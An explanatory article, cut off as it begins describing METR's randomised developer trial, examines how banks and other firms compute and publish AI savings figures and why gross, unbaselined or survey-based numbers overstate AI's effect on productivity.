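# What companies' own figures on AI savings and returns reveal about AI's economic effect

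## What companies report and what forecasters need

An AI value figure is a number a company publishes for what artificial intelligence has saved it, earned it or added to its productivity. Bank of America gave one in September 2026, when its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told an investor conference that 130 to 140 AI projects cost the bank $400 million and generate $800 million in benefits, as Maricic (2026) recounts in *listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls*. Economists who forecast growth have reason to want such figures because official statistics average over every firm in a country, including the many that barely use AI, while a chief executive can describe what happened inside one firm that uses it heavily.

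Taken at face value, the $800 million means that one large bank gets back twice what it spends on AI. Whether a forecaster can also treat it as evidence about the economy depends on what the bank counted, what it compared the result with, and whether a bank with worse results would have published them.

Forecasters already use company numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs economists led by Jan Hatzius used academic studies and company anecdotes to estimate that generative AI raised labour productivity by an average of 23% to 29% where firms had deployed it. The median in the academic studies was 16%.

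### The kinds of AI value figure

Companies count several different things as AI gains. Some figures measure how much employees use AI. Others measure the time or labour a task takes, the firm's output, or its profit.

A sum of money saved or earned comes closest to profit. S&P Global, a financial data company, credited its Kensho Scribe transcription tool with about $9 million a year, and the delivery company FedEx credited an AI image-capture process with a surcharge benefit of more than $180 million a year; Maricic cites both. A surcharge is money that customers pay on top of the ordinary price, so it transfers money from them to FedEx and can raise profit even if FedEx delivers no more parcels. The Spanish bank Santander reported €194 million of "business value" from AI for the first nine months of 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Companies Report AI Gains, but Most Do Not Quantify the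 Payoff* (2026), that total combines added revenue, lower expenses and smaller provisions for loan losses, which are sums a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Smaller provisions raise profit directly, regardless of how much business the bank does.

Hours saved measure effort, which is an input. Saved time raises output only if people do something useful with it, and lowers costs only if the firm pays for fewer hours. In an article on Goldman Sachs data, Fortune (2026) scaled up a saving of 40 to 60 minutes a day per worker to between 33 and 50 hours a day for a team of 50, which it called "recovered productivity". The arithmetic is right, but the total doesn't show whether output rose or costs fell. Many hours-saved figures cover a single tool. For example, Bank of America (2026) puts the saving from EricaAssist, which guides customer service staff while they talk to clients,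 at nearly one minute per call.

A percentage productivity gain usually measures output per hour on one task. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found a median gain of around 30% among companies that quantified such gains, mainly in customer support and software development. Percentages can also be ambiguous. Santander (2026) describes its handling of card fraud claims in Brazil as around 95% faster with AI. The same staff can process twenty times as many claims in an hour if this means each claim takes 95% less time, but slightly less than twice as many if it means the speed of work rose by 95%.

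The share of a company's code that AI writes measures how much its engineers use AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The rise shows that engineers have changed how they work, but Google could be producing twice as much good software, the same amount, or more code that does no more than the old code did. Executives sometimes treat this measure of use as a measure of productivity. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, its finance chief introduced an earlier figure of about 50% with the words "We look at coding productivity," according to Computer Weekly.

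Figures for jobs avoided also measure saved effort, expressed as a number of people. Moynihan has said that AI coding tools save Bank of America about 2,000 people's worth of work, in a bank with 18,000 developers, according to The Stack's *Bank of America CEO says AI "saves" 2,000 coding jobs*. That equals about 11% of the developers, but it does not mean that 2,000 of them left. The figure is the difference between the staff the bank believes it would have needed for the same work without the tools and the staff it actually has. Readers can observe only the actual staff.

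Vendors also publish claims about what their customers gain, usually in costs or profit, but these vendors have something to sell. Maricic, who is also a source here, is one example. He runs a firm that helps financial institutions get more from their AI spending, and he writes that 40 engagements with such clients suggest optimisation can remove about 40% of a firm's annual AI bill. That may well be true for those clients, but they chose to hire someone to cut the bill and presumably had more to cut than most.

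### Realised or expected, gross or net

Whether a gain has already happened can matter more than its size, and many of the largest gains companies report are still forecasts. The French bank Société Générale plans to save $2.1 billion by 2029 and attributes as much as $669 million of that to AI, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). Such forecasts are typical of how executives talk. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyzed 490,000 transcripts of the calls on which US companies discuss their results with investors, and found that about 95% of the sentences on productivity that mention AI refer to future gains.

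Santander has published both expected and realised figures. In its strategic plan of February 2026, Santander (2026) said it expected more than €1 billion of business value a year from data and AI by 2028. The bank realised €35 million in the first quarter of 2026 and €194 million over the first nine months, so the second and third quarters averaged about €80 million each. A billion a year is €250 million a quarter, so the bank was realising value at about a third of the rate it expected by 2028.

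It is unclear whether Santander's target covers one year or three. On a later page about its AI strategy, the bank gives it as more than €1 billion "between 2026 and 2028", which on a plain reading is a three-year total. *Santander multiplica por cinco el valor generado con la inteligencia artificial* (Jiménez, 2026) again gives it as an annual sum in 2028. Earning €1 billion from AI in 2028 alone would meet both versions, but earning it evenly over three years would meet only the three-year total and reach a third of the annual target.

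Gross benefit is the gain before subtracting the cost of the AI and its introduction, and net benefit is what remains after. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, chief executive Jamie Dimon said in June 2025 that the bank gets "benefits around $2 billion to pay for the $2 billion" it spends, as quoted by Maricic. The gross benefit is $2 billion and the net benefit is roughly zero, and a headline could accurately report either. Bank of America's $800 million is also a gross figure. Its net benefit is $400 million if the $400 million cost covers everything the bank spent to get the projects working, including staff time, training and data preparation as well as software.

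Whether a figure covers one project or the whole company matters most for percentages, because a large gain on one task can be a small gain for the company. Suppose developers spend a fifth of their week on tasks where AI raises output per hour by 30%. Those tasks now take 77% of the time they used to, which frees a little under 5% of the developers' week. If developers are a tenth of the staff, the company has freed less than 0.5% of its working hours, but it can still report the same improvement as a 30% gain.

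A listed company has to publish financial accounts. Accounting standards fix what counts as revenue or expense in them, and an auditor examines the annual ones. The accounts have no line for AI, so any figure a company gives for AI's share is voluntary disclosure. The company chooses the definition and the period, and can drop the figure the next year. Meta reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and said that AI was helping its advertising business but, as EconoTimes points out, did not quantify AI's share. Santander published its €194 million without breaking it down by category or explaining the calculation.

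Companies were voluntarily reporting key performance indicators long before AI. These are operating measures, such as the number of customers or users, that appear alongside the accounts. One example is Bank of America's count of more than 400,000 AI prompts a day, which CIO Dive (2026) reported from the bank's second-quarter earnings call. More than 200,000 employees use the bank's AI tools, so this is about two prompts per employee per day. A company can also pay for assurance, which is an outside party's check of a reported figure. Assurance ranges from a limited review of how the company arrived at a number to a financial audit, the strictest form.

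### What a forecaster is trying to estimate

Forecasters of AI's economic effect mostly want to know the growth of either labour productivity or total factor productivity. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more labour or more capital (machines, buildings, software and the like) cannot explain. Economists calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of national income. They treat the result as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation.

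Suppose that in one year a country's output rises by 3%, its hours worked stay the same and its capital rises by 6%, and that a third of its income goes to the owners of capital. Then:

Labour productivity growth = 3% − 0% = 3%

Total factor productivity growth = 3% − (⅔ × 0%) − (⅓ × 6%) = 1%

Workers in this country produce 3% more per hour, but two of those three percentage points come from having more equipment, and only the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. The difference matters for AI because AI needs a lot of equipment. Filling data centres with expensive chips can raise labour productivity while total factor productivity hardly changes. Forecasters of total factor productivity therefore have to account for the cost of the capital, which gross benefit figures leave out.

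Both targets are growth rates, but most AI value figures are levels. If Bank of America saves $800 million this year and $800 million again next year, the bank can report the same figure both times, but the second year's saving adds nothing to growth that year because the bank is no more productive than it was the year before. The saving has to get larger every year to keep contributing to growth.

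Company figures also don't usually include both output and hours worked, which are needed to calculate productivity. A total that combines revenue with cost savings can't be converted into output per hour without a breakdown. Figures for hours saved cover hours but not output, and the share of code written by AI covers neither. Aggregate statistics have so far done little to settle how AI affects productivity. As of July 2026, the St. Louis Fed judged that AI's effects were "not yet clearly visible" in aggregate productivity data.

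### From the true effect to the national total

A company's figure on AI savings goes through six stages between a change in somebody's working day and a national forecast: the true effect, the internal calculation, the decision to publish, the chosen definition, the outside check and the national total. A call centre is a convenient example because banks publish a good deal about theirs.

AI's true effect is the difference between what happened with AI and what would have happened without it. Companies can observe only the first. If a bank's calls get a minute shorter after it introduces an AI tool, the reason may be the tool, but it may also be a better app or more experienced staff hired around the same time. To calculate any saving from AI, the bank needs a baseline, an estimate of how long the calls would have been without it.

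The bank internally assigns a dollar value to a change such as shorter calls. Bank of America's technology chief, Gopalkrishnan, described the principle in American Banker's *'Revenue opportunities everywhere'*: "Every second of handle time in a call center is worth X dollars." X has a cash value if shorter calls let the bank serve more customers with the same staff, or the same customers with fewer staff. If the staff wait longer between calls instead, the bank pays the same wages as before, and the calculated saving does not appear in its accounts.

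Few companies publish figures on how AI affects their finances. In a March count that Fortune reported, only 1% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms had quantified AI's effect on their earnings. Forecasters who see only the published figures are relying on a sample that the companies selected, so they need some idea of how companies decide whether to publish.

Companies that publish figures must also decide what counts as AI. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted by Sherwood News found that many companies group AI with broader automation and productivity programmes, which makes AI's own effect hard to separate. A call centre that introduces a language model and an ordinary self-service menu in the same year could report the savings from both as AI savings. Santander seems to have changed its definition during 2026. In February its "business value" meant cost savings plus revenues,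 and by October it also included lower loan-loss provisions. The bank may always have meant to count them, but outsiders couldn't have known that from the February wording.

An outside reviewer could catch a mistake at any of the earlier stages, but how much they catch depends on what the company asks them to examine. A reviewer who confirms that the bank multiplied seconds by X correctly has not confirmed that the baseline is right or that X is the right price.

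Finally, the forecaster has to estimate what one firm's result means for the national total. Some gains are smaller for the economy than for the firm. FedEx's surcharge is a cost to the businesses that pay it, and a bank that wins customers with a better service may take them from another bank. Other gains never enter the total. Santander expects automated handling of about 240,000 calls a year in the UK to save its staff around 45,000 hours and its customers around 26,000. The staff hours can become output if the bank puts them to use. The customers' hours are a real benefit to them, but gross domestic product does not count time spent waiting for a bank, so it will not include the time they save.

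## How a company calculates its AI savings

To express saved time in dollars, a company multiplies the hours by what its employees cost, then subtracts what it spent on saving them. In full, the calculation is:

Net benefit = (users × hours saved per user × hourly cost × realisation share) − (licences + computing + training + checking)

The realisation share is the part of saved time that becomes extra output or lower cost. A company's figure can look complete even if it leaves out this share and everything after the minus sign.

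### Where the numbers come from

Companies tend to get the number of users from the department that buys the software, which knows how many licences it has paid for, but far fewer people may use the tool. Tan Su Shan, chief executive of the Singaporean bank DBS, writes in the *CEO reflections* chapter of its annual report that every employee in its core markets has access to DBS-GPT, its in-house assistant. Fintech News Singapore put active users at more than 60% of staff in February 2026. Counting everyone with access would therefore overstate the number of users by as much as two-thirds.

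A company can get its figure for hours saved per user from a staff survey, from the software vendor or by timing people at work. Surveys are cheap, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Timing people is better, though companies tend to time the tasks that AI does well. DBS's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, saves its data professionals up to 20% of their time on certain coding tasks, according to Tan. That is a maximum for part of a job, so multiplying it by a whole working week would overstate the savings. Companies should also deduct the time people spend correcting the AI's output.

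The finance department supplies the hourly cost, which may cover wages alone or also include payroll taxes, pensions and office space. Including these extra costs makes every saved hour look more valuable, but the company still pays the same rent when an employee finishes a report three hours early.

No department naturally supplies the realisation share, which probably has less evidence behind it than any other term in the formula. Someone who saves three hours a week might serve more customers, take more care over the same work or go home earlier. Bank of America's *BofA Securities Financial Services Conference* (2026), a transcript of Moynihan's talk to investors that February, gives an example of a company putting staff time to another use. The bank moved about 1,000 people from its branches into business banking, which serves small and medium-sized companies. It was already paying them,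 so it gains only if they bring in more business than they did in the branches.

In *The trust*, Chaban (2026) interviewed DBS's chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, for the website of Google Cloud, one of the bank's suppliers. Panchmatia reasoned that saving salespeople 30% to 40% of the time they spend preparing for calls lets them do 30% to 40% more selling, though he conceded that revenue might not rise by 30%. Selling time would rise that much only if salespeople spent as long preparing as selling. A salesperson who prepares for 10 hours a week and sells for 25 would gain three to four hours, or 12% to 16% more selling time.

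A company gets invoices for AI licences and computing, but it can easily miss the cost of training staff and checking the AI's output, because that cost is mostly staff time.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 10,000 office staff, and a survey finds it saves each of them three hours a week. Each works 46 weeks a year, after holidays and sick leave, and costs the company $60 an hour.

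| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value if everyone saves three hours | 10,000 × 3 × 46 × $60 | $82.8 million |
| Only half the staff use the tool | × ½ | $41.4 million |
| They save two hours, not three | × ⅔ | $27.6 million |
| The company realises 40% of the saved time | × 0.4 | $11.0 million |
| The company subtracts its costs | − $7.6 million | $3.4 million |

The costs are $3.6 million for licences at $30 a month each, $1.5 million for computing, $1.2 million for two hours of training per person and $1.3 million for a team that checks the assistant's work. The company pays for all 10,000 licences, including those of the 5,000 people who never open the tool.

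The first figure in the table, $82.8 million, is about 24 times the last, $3.4 million. A company could publish the first figure without making an arithmetic mistake, and readers couldn't work out the last figure from it.

The net benefit also depends heavily on the realisation share. At 60% it would be $9.0 million, and at 25% the company would lose $0.7 million. Since hardly anyone measures this share, two honest finance departments could disagree about whether the same tool pays for itself. The net benefit can also rise from one year to the next without anyone working faster. If the company needs no further training in the second year, its costs fall to $6.4 million and the net benefit rises to $4.6 million.

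### Choosing a baseline

The simplest way to estimate how long work would have taken without AI is to use how long it took before. If a call centre's average call lasted eight minutes before the company introduced an AI tool and lasts seven minutes now, a before-and-after comparison attributes the whole minute saved to the tool, which assumes that nothing else changed. Other things usually do change at a large bank. Moynihan said in February 2026 that Bank of America had 213,000 employees, down from a peak of 305,000 in the early 2010s, and that its consumer business had shrunk from 100,000 people to 50,000 as branches closed and customers moved online. Total headcount was about the same in 2025 as in 2015, even though he estimated that parts of the company had grown by 30% to 50%. So the bank had been doing more work with the same number of people for years before its staff had generative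 AI. If it does so again in 2026, a comparison with 2025 can't show whether AI helped.

The bank's audit department illustrates the same problem. Moynihan said it had grown from 600 or 700 people before the 2008 financial crisis to 1,400, and that AI would let the bank bring the number down again. Earlier in the talk, he had welcomed a change in supervision that would have regulators focus on material problems instead of writing up small ones. Lighter supervision could itself reduce the need for auditors, but a before-and-after comparison of headcount would count the whole reduction as an AI saving.

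A matched control group deals with some of this. The company compares the first call centre with a second that has similar customers and staff but no AI tool, over the same months. If calls at the second centre went from eight minutes to seven and a half, then half of the first centre's one-minute improvement would have happened anyway, and the tool saved 30 seconds. But the centres may still differ in ways the company didn't match. If the first centre got the tool because its manager was keen on new technology, that manager may have made other improvements too.

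Random assignment removes this difference, at least on average. A company that plans to give everyone the tool but can't do it all at once can choose the order by lottery. If twenty teams start in January and another twenty in July, the only systematic difference between the groups for those six months is the tool. But the comparison ends in July, so this method gives no direct evidence of what happens after a year or two, when people have got better at using the tool or stopped using it. Teams in the two groups may also share tips and drafts, which makes the groups more alike and the measured effect too small.

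Measuring added revenue also requires a baseline, and the result depends on which customers the company compares. Suppose a bank sends AI-written suggestions to 900,000 customers and withholds them from 100,000 others chosen at random. Over a year it earns $52 from each customer in the first group and $50 from each in the second, so the suggestions added $2 × 900,000, or $1.8 million. Within the first group, the 200,000 customers who tapped on a suggestion earned the bank $80 each, while the 700,000 who didn't earned it $44 each. Comparing these two sets of customers gives a gain of $36 × 200,000, or $7.2 million. That is four times the actual gain, because the customers who tapped were already more interested in the bank's products.

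When companies calculate avoided losses, their most common error is to compare the AI with having no system at all. A bank whose AI blocks a suspicious $500 payment has not necessarily avoided a $500 loss, since the payment may have been legitimate or the bank's older software might have blocked it too. The bank would get a better estimate by running both systems on the same payments, counting the fraud that only the new one catches, and subtracting the cost of the legitimate payments it wrongly stops. Lower loan-loss provisions are even harder to attribute to AI, because they depend on the bank's forecast of how many borrowers will default and can fall because the economy has improved.

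### Crediting one saving to several programmes

Large companies run many improvement programmes at once, and the manager of each has to show results. Suppose a call centre's annual wage bill falls by $5 million in a year when it introduces an AI assistant, moves to new telephone software and retrains its staff. If each of the three managers compares the wage bill before and after, each will report savings of $5 million, and the company's reported savings will total $15 million even though it saved only $5 million.

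Even with good control groups, a company that tests each AI tool separately and adds up the savings will overstate its total if the tools affect the same work. Suppose a bank's staff spend 10 million minutes a year on calls. A chatbot that answers 30% of calls would save 3 million minutes by itself, and an assistant that shortens calls by 20% would save 2 million by itself. Together they would save 4.4 million, not 5 million, because the assistant can't shorten calls the chatbot has already answered. The error tends to grow with the number of tools.

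Santander's AI savings may overlap with the savings from its ONE Transformation programme. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, the bank attributed its record underlying profit to ONE Transformation, which includes shared technology platforms and a lower cost of serving customers. It also reports AI "business value" that includes expense savings. Savings from an AI tool that runs on a shared platform and makes customers cheaper to serve could be counted under either.

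According to The Stack, AI coding tools save Bank of America about 2,000 people's worth of work. In February 2026 Moynihan also said that the bank had "engineered 2,000 jobs out in 4 months", because its headcount had stayed flat after it took on more than 2,000 graduates. The second figure covers the whole company and all kinds of efficiency projects, so the two may overlap a lot or not at all, and 4,000 would be a guess at the total.

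To discourage double counting, a company can cut a department's budget by the saving its manager claims. Managers would then have a reason not to claim the same $5 million three times.

### Bank of America's $800 million

In the September 2026 remarks that Maricic quotes, Moynihan put the cost at $400 million and the benefit at $800 million, but gave no number of users or hours, no baseline and no realisation share. He also did not say what period either sum covers. If the bank spent $400 million once and gets $800 million every year, its net benefit after five years will be $3.6 billion. If it has to spend the $400 million every year, the net benefit will be $2 billion.

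American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'* reported that by June, Bank of America had spent around $250 million in 2026 on new deployments of AI. At that pace it would have spent roughly $400 million by the time Moynihan spoke in September, so the $400 million may be only that year's spending to date. If so, it would leave out most of what the bank spent in earlier years. Moynihan said in February that the bank had spent about $3 billion over a decade on cleaning up its data, and that it had learned from AI that its data "has to be perfect". Some of that $3 billion should count as a cost of AI, but not all of it, because clean data has many other uses in a bank.

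It is also unclear how much of the $800 million the bank had already realized. Constellation Research's *Bank of America's AI usage* quotes Moynihan as saying in July that the bank had approved more than 300 AI uses, including 114 live generative AI uses, 34 of them fully implemented. The 130 to 140 projects in September are much closer to the number of live uses than to the number fully implemented. If most of them were still being rolled out, the $800 million may be what they will be worth each year once the rollout is complete.

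The figure is also hard to reconcile with the bank's best-known claim about AI. The bank's technology chief said in American Banker that Erica, the virtual assistant in its mobile app, does the work of 11,000 call centre staff. At an assumed $75,000 a year each, those staff would cost $825 million, more than the $800 million benefit Moynihan reported for all 130 to 140 projects. The $800 million most likely excludes Erica, because Erica is much older than generative AI.

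The 11,000 figure depends heavily on the baseline. In February, Moynihan said that 20 million people use Erica 150 to 200 million times a quarter. Eleven thousand full-time staff work about 5.5 million hours in a quarter, so the figure fits if each use replaces about two minutes of staff time. But people ask an app things they would never phone a bank about. If only a quarter of those uses would otherwise have been calls, Erica replaces the work of about 2,750 people, which would still be a large saving.

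Another way to look for AI's effect is in the bank's accounts. In *Bank of America's AI bet is starting to pay off*, Estrada (2026) asked the bank's finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, how he would define an "AI efficiency ratio". Borthwick pointed to the ordinary efficiency ratio, which is expenses divided by revenue. It had improved from 63% to 59% in a year, and he said AI had helped.

The bank's efficiency ratio improved by about 3.6 percentage points, which is worth about $1.1 billion a quarter on quarterly revenue of $31.6 billion. If the $800 million is an annual sum, it comes to $200 million a quarter, or 0.6 points. Even if all of that were cost savings the bank didn't have a year earlier, AI would account for less than a fifth of the improvement. Much of the rest probably came from net interest income, which is what a bank earns on loans and securities minus what it pays depositors.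 Moynihan had told investors in February to expect this income to grow by 5% to 7% in 2026, largely because old loans and investments were being replaced at better rates. He added that the efficiency ratio had been at its lowest when interest made up more of the bank's revenue.

According to PYMNTS, the bank plans to double its AI budget in 2027, which suggests that it trusts its figure. The benefit may not double as well, because companies generally start with the projects they expect to pay best.

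### JPMorgan and Santander

JPMorgan Chase has disclosed even less than Bank of America. Dimon gave round figures of $2 billion in gross benefits and $2 billion in spending, but did not explain how the bank calculated them. Four months later, the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned analysts that savings from AI are "hard to prove", Maricic reports. Finance chiefs have reasons to be cautious on an earnings call, but the baseline problem would also explain Barnum's remark.

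JPMorgan's chief data and analytics officer, Teresa Heitsenrether, sounded more confident. She said the value was "very quantifiable" but came mostly from traditional machine learning, in areas such as fraud and credit card marketing, according to American Banker's *Bank of America, JPMorganChase execs report returns on AI*. She and Barnum can both be right. A bank can send a card offer to only some customers, or run two fraud models on the same payments, and get a clear result within months. It is much harder to work out how saving an analyst 20 minutes affected the bank's expenses. If most of the $2 billion comes from fraud and marketing, it is reasonably good evidence about a technology that banks have used for years, but little evidence about generative AI. JPMorgan has not split the figure between traditional machine learning and generative AI.

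Santander's €194 million figure clearly covers the first nine months of 2026, but the bank has not explained how it calculated the amount, according to EconoTimes. It also has not said how much the AI cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether the net benefit is positive.

Santander made a profit of €14.1 billion in 2025. At that rate, €194 million is only 1.8% of nine months' profit. AI's share is probably no higher than that, because profit is what remains after tax and all other costs, and the bank has not said that its AI figure also deducts them. Such a small figure is easier to believe than a huge one but harder to confirm from the accounts, since a small change in interest rates or loan defaults could move profit by more than 1.8%.

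### DBS and its control groups

Of the four banks, DBS has given the fullest account of its method. It reported about S$1 billion (Singapore dollars) of "economic value" from AI for 2025, up from S$750 million in 2024. "A large part is test and control," Panchmatia told Chaban. The bank compares a group of people who get the AI with a group who don't, and "the delta is what we count as AI value."

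This is the right kind of baseline, but its quality depends on who is in the groups, and the published descriptions differ on that. A company news page from FCC Singapore says DBS compares customers who were offered AI-driven solutions with a control group, while Fintech News Singapore describes a comparison between "AI-enabled customers" and control groups. The two descriptions agree if "AI-enabled" means everyone who received an offer, but if it means only the customers who accepted, DBS could be making the mistake that gave $7.2 million instead of $1.8 million in the earlier example. Panchmatia didn't say whether DBS picks the groups at random, how large they are or how it converts test results into an annual value. "A large part" also implies that some of the S$1 billion comes from another method.

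Forrester's *DBS Bank's Billion-Dollar AI Dream — Realized* calls the approach rigorous and sorts the value into increased revenue, cost savings and risk avoidance, but doesn't give the amount for each. The split matters because a dollar of cost saved adds a dollar to profit before tax, while a dollar of extra fee income may add less if the bank has to pay someone to earn it.

DBS has also changed what it calls the figure, and perhaps what it counts. In its annual report for 2022, the bank said its AI uses had brought in about S$150 million "in revenue" and that it aspired to S$1 billion within five years. The Edge Singapore reported another $30 million for that year from cost avoidance, which included fraud prevention and productivity gains, so the S$150 million evidently left those out. By 2023 the bank had S$370 million of "economic value", according to Forrester, which treats the S$1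 billion for 2025 as the old target reached early. That may be right, but if the target was for revenue and the result also includes avoided costs and losses, the two don't measure the same thing. From 2022 to 2025 the figure grew nearly sevenfold if the extra $30 million is left out of the 2022 total, and between five and six times if it is included.

DBS also defines AI broadly. Its *CIO statement* attributes the S$1 billion to "data analytics and AI/ML initiatives", with more than 2,000 models in over 430 uses. Many of these are probably statistical models of the kind banks used before chatbots. With that many, the uses could also easily overlap in the way described above, and the bank hasn't explained whether it adjusts for this.

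The total is still plausible when compared with the bank's accounts. DBS (2026) reported income of S$22.9 billion for 2025, so the AI figure equals 4.4% of income. Income grew by 3%, or nearly S$700 million, while the AI figure grew by S$250 million. If all of that S$250 million were income, AI would account for more than a third of the bank's income growth. That share is large but not implausible for a year when falling interest rates were holding the bank back.

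By the same measure, Bank of America's $800 million is about 0.6% of its revenue, if the figure is annual. Much of the sevenfold gap between the banks probably comes from differences in what they count, rather than from DBS getting more out of AI. DBS includes years of accumulated analytics and machine learning, while Bank of America reported on 130 to 140 projects and apparently left out its largest one. Neither bank publishes enough for an outsider to put the two figures on the same basis.

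DBS's method may also become harder to use. Tan said in February 2026 that AI's value would be more difficult to isolate as it spread through daily work, Fintech News Singapore reported. A bank can withhold a marketing message from some of its customers indefinitely, but DBS has already given DBS-GPT to everyone in its core markets, so it has no similar group of employees there who lack access. Tan expects more of the benefit to come as "capacity building" and writes that the bank will look to track "productivity saves and capacity gains" as it redesigns its operations around AI. Capacity gains are also saved time, so DBS will need a realisation share to convert them into money, and Tan doesn't give one.

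## Perceived gains compared with measured gains

DBS tests some of its AI by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. Many companies simply ask workers or executives how much AI has helped, and the improvement they report is a perceived gain. If a company uses a perceived gain as the hours saved per user in its savings formula, any error in that figure carries through to the gross benefit.

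### What 734 finance executives reported

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports what 734 finance executives at US firms, most of them chief financial officers, said AI had done for their companies in 2025. Of the responses, 602 came from a regular survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives had less reason to exaggerate to researchers than they would to investors on an earnings call.

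In one question, the researchers asked executives how their firm's use of AI had affected its labour productivity over the previous 12 months. Executives answered by choosing a band, and the researchers converted each band into a percentage to calculate an average.

| Executive's answer | Value in the average |
|---|---|
| Increased by more than 10% | 15% |
| Increased by 5.1% to 10% | 7.5% |
| Increased by 1% to 5% | 3% |
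| Little to no change | 0% |

Decreases used the same bands with a minus sign, and the researchers left out anyone who was unsure. Each band counts as its midpoint, except the top one, which has no upper limit and counts as five points above its lower limit.

The average perceived gain for 2025 was 1.8%, but the median was zero, so at least half of the executives reported little or no gain. The average is only a rough guide to the size of the gain, because it depends on the value assigned to each band of answers. For example, the average would be 1.8% if 62 of 100 executives chose "little to no change", 25 chose the band counted as 3%, 12 chose the band counted as 7.5% and one chose the band counted as 15%. Counting each band at its lower limit would cut that average to about 1.0%.

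The same executives also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and its number of employees. The researchers used these two answers to calculate a second figure, the implied gain:

Implied gain = revenue growth attributed to AI − employment growth attributed to AI

A firm that credits AI with 3% more revenue and the same number of staff has an implied gain of 3%. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the perceived gain. Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026) repeats the calculation with the lower and then the upper end of each band, and the perceived gain is still larger, so the choice of values for the bands doesn't explain the difference.

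Both the 1.8% and the 0.6% figures are based on executives' opinions. The revenue effect comes from each executive's guess at what revenue would have been without AI, not from the firms' accounts. The two figures show that executives' answers about productivity don't match their answers about revenue and employment. The true gain could be above or below both.

### Late revenue, better quality or exaggeration

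Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between perceived and measured gains probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that don't yet show up in revenue. Staff may finish tasks faster with AI while the firm is still experimenting and training people, and the extra sales come later. Economists have seen similar delays with earlier technologies.

Their main evidence for a delay is that the perceived gain for 2025 closely matches the implied gain that executives expected for 2026 in all four industry groups they studied. Both gains averaged 1.8% overall. This is what one would expect if revenue lags a year behind productivity.

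Executives' optimism about AI could also explain this. The 2026 figure was a forecast from the same people in the same survey. They also expected their perceived gain to rise to 3.0% in 2026, which would leave the gap at 1.2 percentage points, the same as in 2025. There could still be a delay, with revenue continuing to trail behind a growing gain. But in a survey like this, a delay that never ends would look the same as exaggeration.

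The researchers compared the revenue growth that executives in each industry expected with what the same firms later reported, and found that the two were close. This is some reason to trust the executives' forecasts of total revenue, but much less reason to trust their estimates of AI's share, because a finance chief can predict next year's sales accurately without knowing how much of them AI caused.

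A better test would use the firms' accounts. If the gains are real but have not yet shown up in revenue, revenue per worker should grow faster over the next year or two at firms that reported large gains in 2025 than at similar firms that reported none. If the executives exaggerated, it should grow at about the same rate in both groups.

Unmeasured improvements in quality could explain part of the gap. A firm might use AI to give customers better service at the same price, which would leave its revenue unchanged. The executives estimated that AI improved the quality of their products or services in 2025 by about 0.5% at small firms and 0.7% at large ones. Even if none of that improvement reached revenue, it would account for only around half of the gap. The comparison is crude because it isn't obvious what a 0.5% improvement in service means.

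Some executives may also have counted saved time as output. Apart from output per worker, the largest improvement they reported at both small and large firms was in the speed or accuracy of decisions. A manager who reaches the same decision two days sooner may well feel more productive, but the firm sells no more unless those two days mattered. If unused time explained the whole gap, the firms' realisation share would be about a third.

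Some delay is likely, because most of these firms had only recently started spending on AI and more than 40% had not invested in it in 2025. But the survey can't show how much of the gap is delay and how much is optimism, which the researchers list as a limitation. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that the missing 1.2 points will show up later as revenue.

### How most firms can report no gain when the average is positive

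A larger survey found much smaller gains. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years (an earlier abstract of the paper gave "over 80%"), and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

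These results are consistent because the average includes the minority of firms that reported an effect. If 89 firms in 100 gain nothing and the other 11 gain an average of 2.6%, the average for all 100 is 0.29%. A journalist could use this survey to report either that AI has done nothing for nine firms in ten or that it has raised productivity.

The 0.29% also depends on the values the researchers gave the bands. They counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and a gain of more than 5% as 7.5%, so the true average is smaller if most firms in the lower band gained only 1%. But an executive whose firm gained 0.3% would probably not notice and would answer "no impact", which counts as zero. If all of the 89% had gained 0.3% without noticing, the average would nearly double. Such a survey could easily miss a small gain spread across many firms, though that gain would matter to a national forecast.

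US executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported an average productivity gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while finance executives in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey reported 1.8% in a single year. The firms in the two samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The wording may matter more, because Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, whereas the Duke and Federal Reserve survey asked about output per worker. When Baslandze and colleagues used revenue instead, their estimate from that survey fell to 0.6%, much closer to the first survey's figure. Executives seem to attribute smaller gains to AI when they have to think about sales.

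Executives in the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three. Expectations also differed between executives and employees. US executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while US employees who answered the same question expected an increase of 0.5%.

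### METR's trials with software developers

To check people's estimates of how AI affects their work, researchers need to measure its effect on those same people. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 software developers who had an average of five years' experience with the established open-source projects they worked on. The developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

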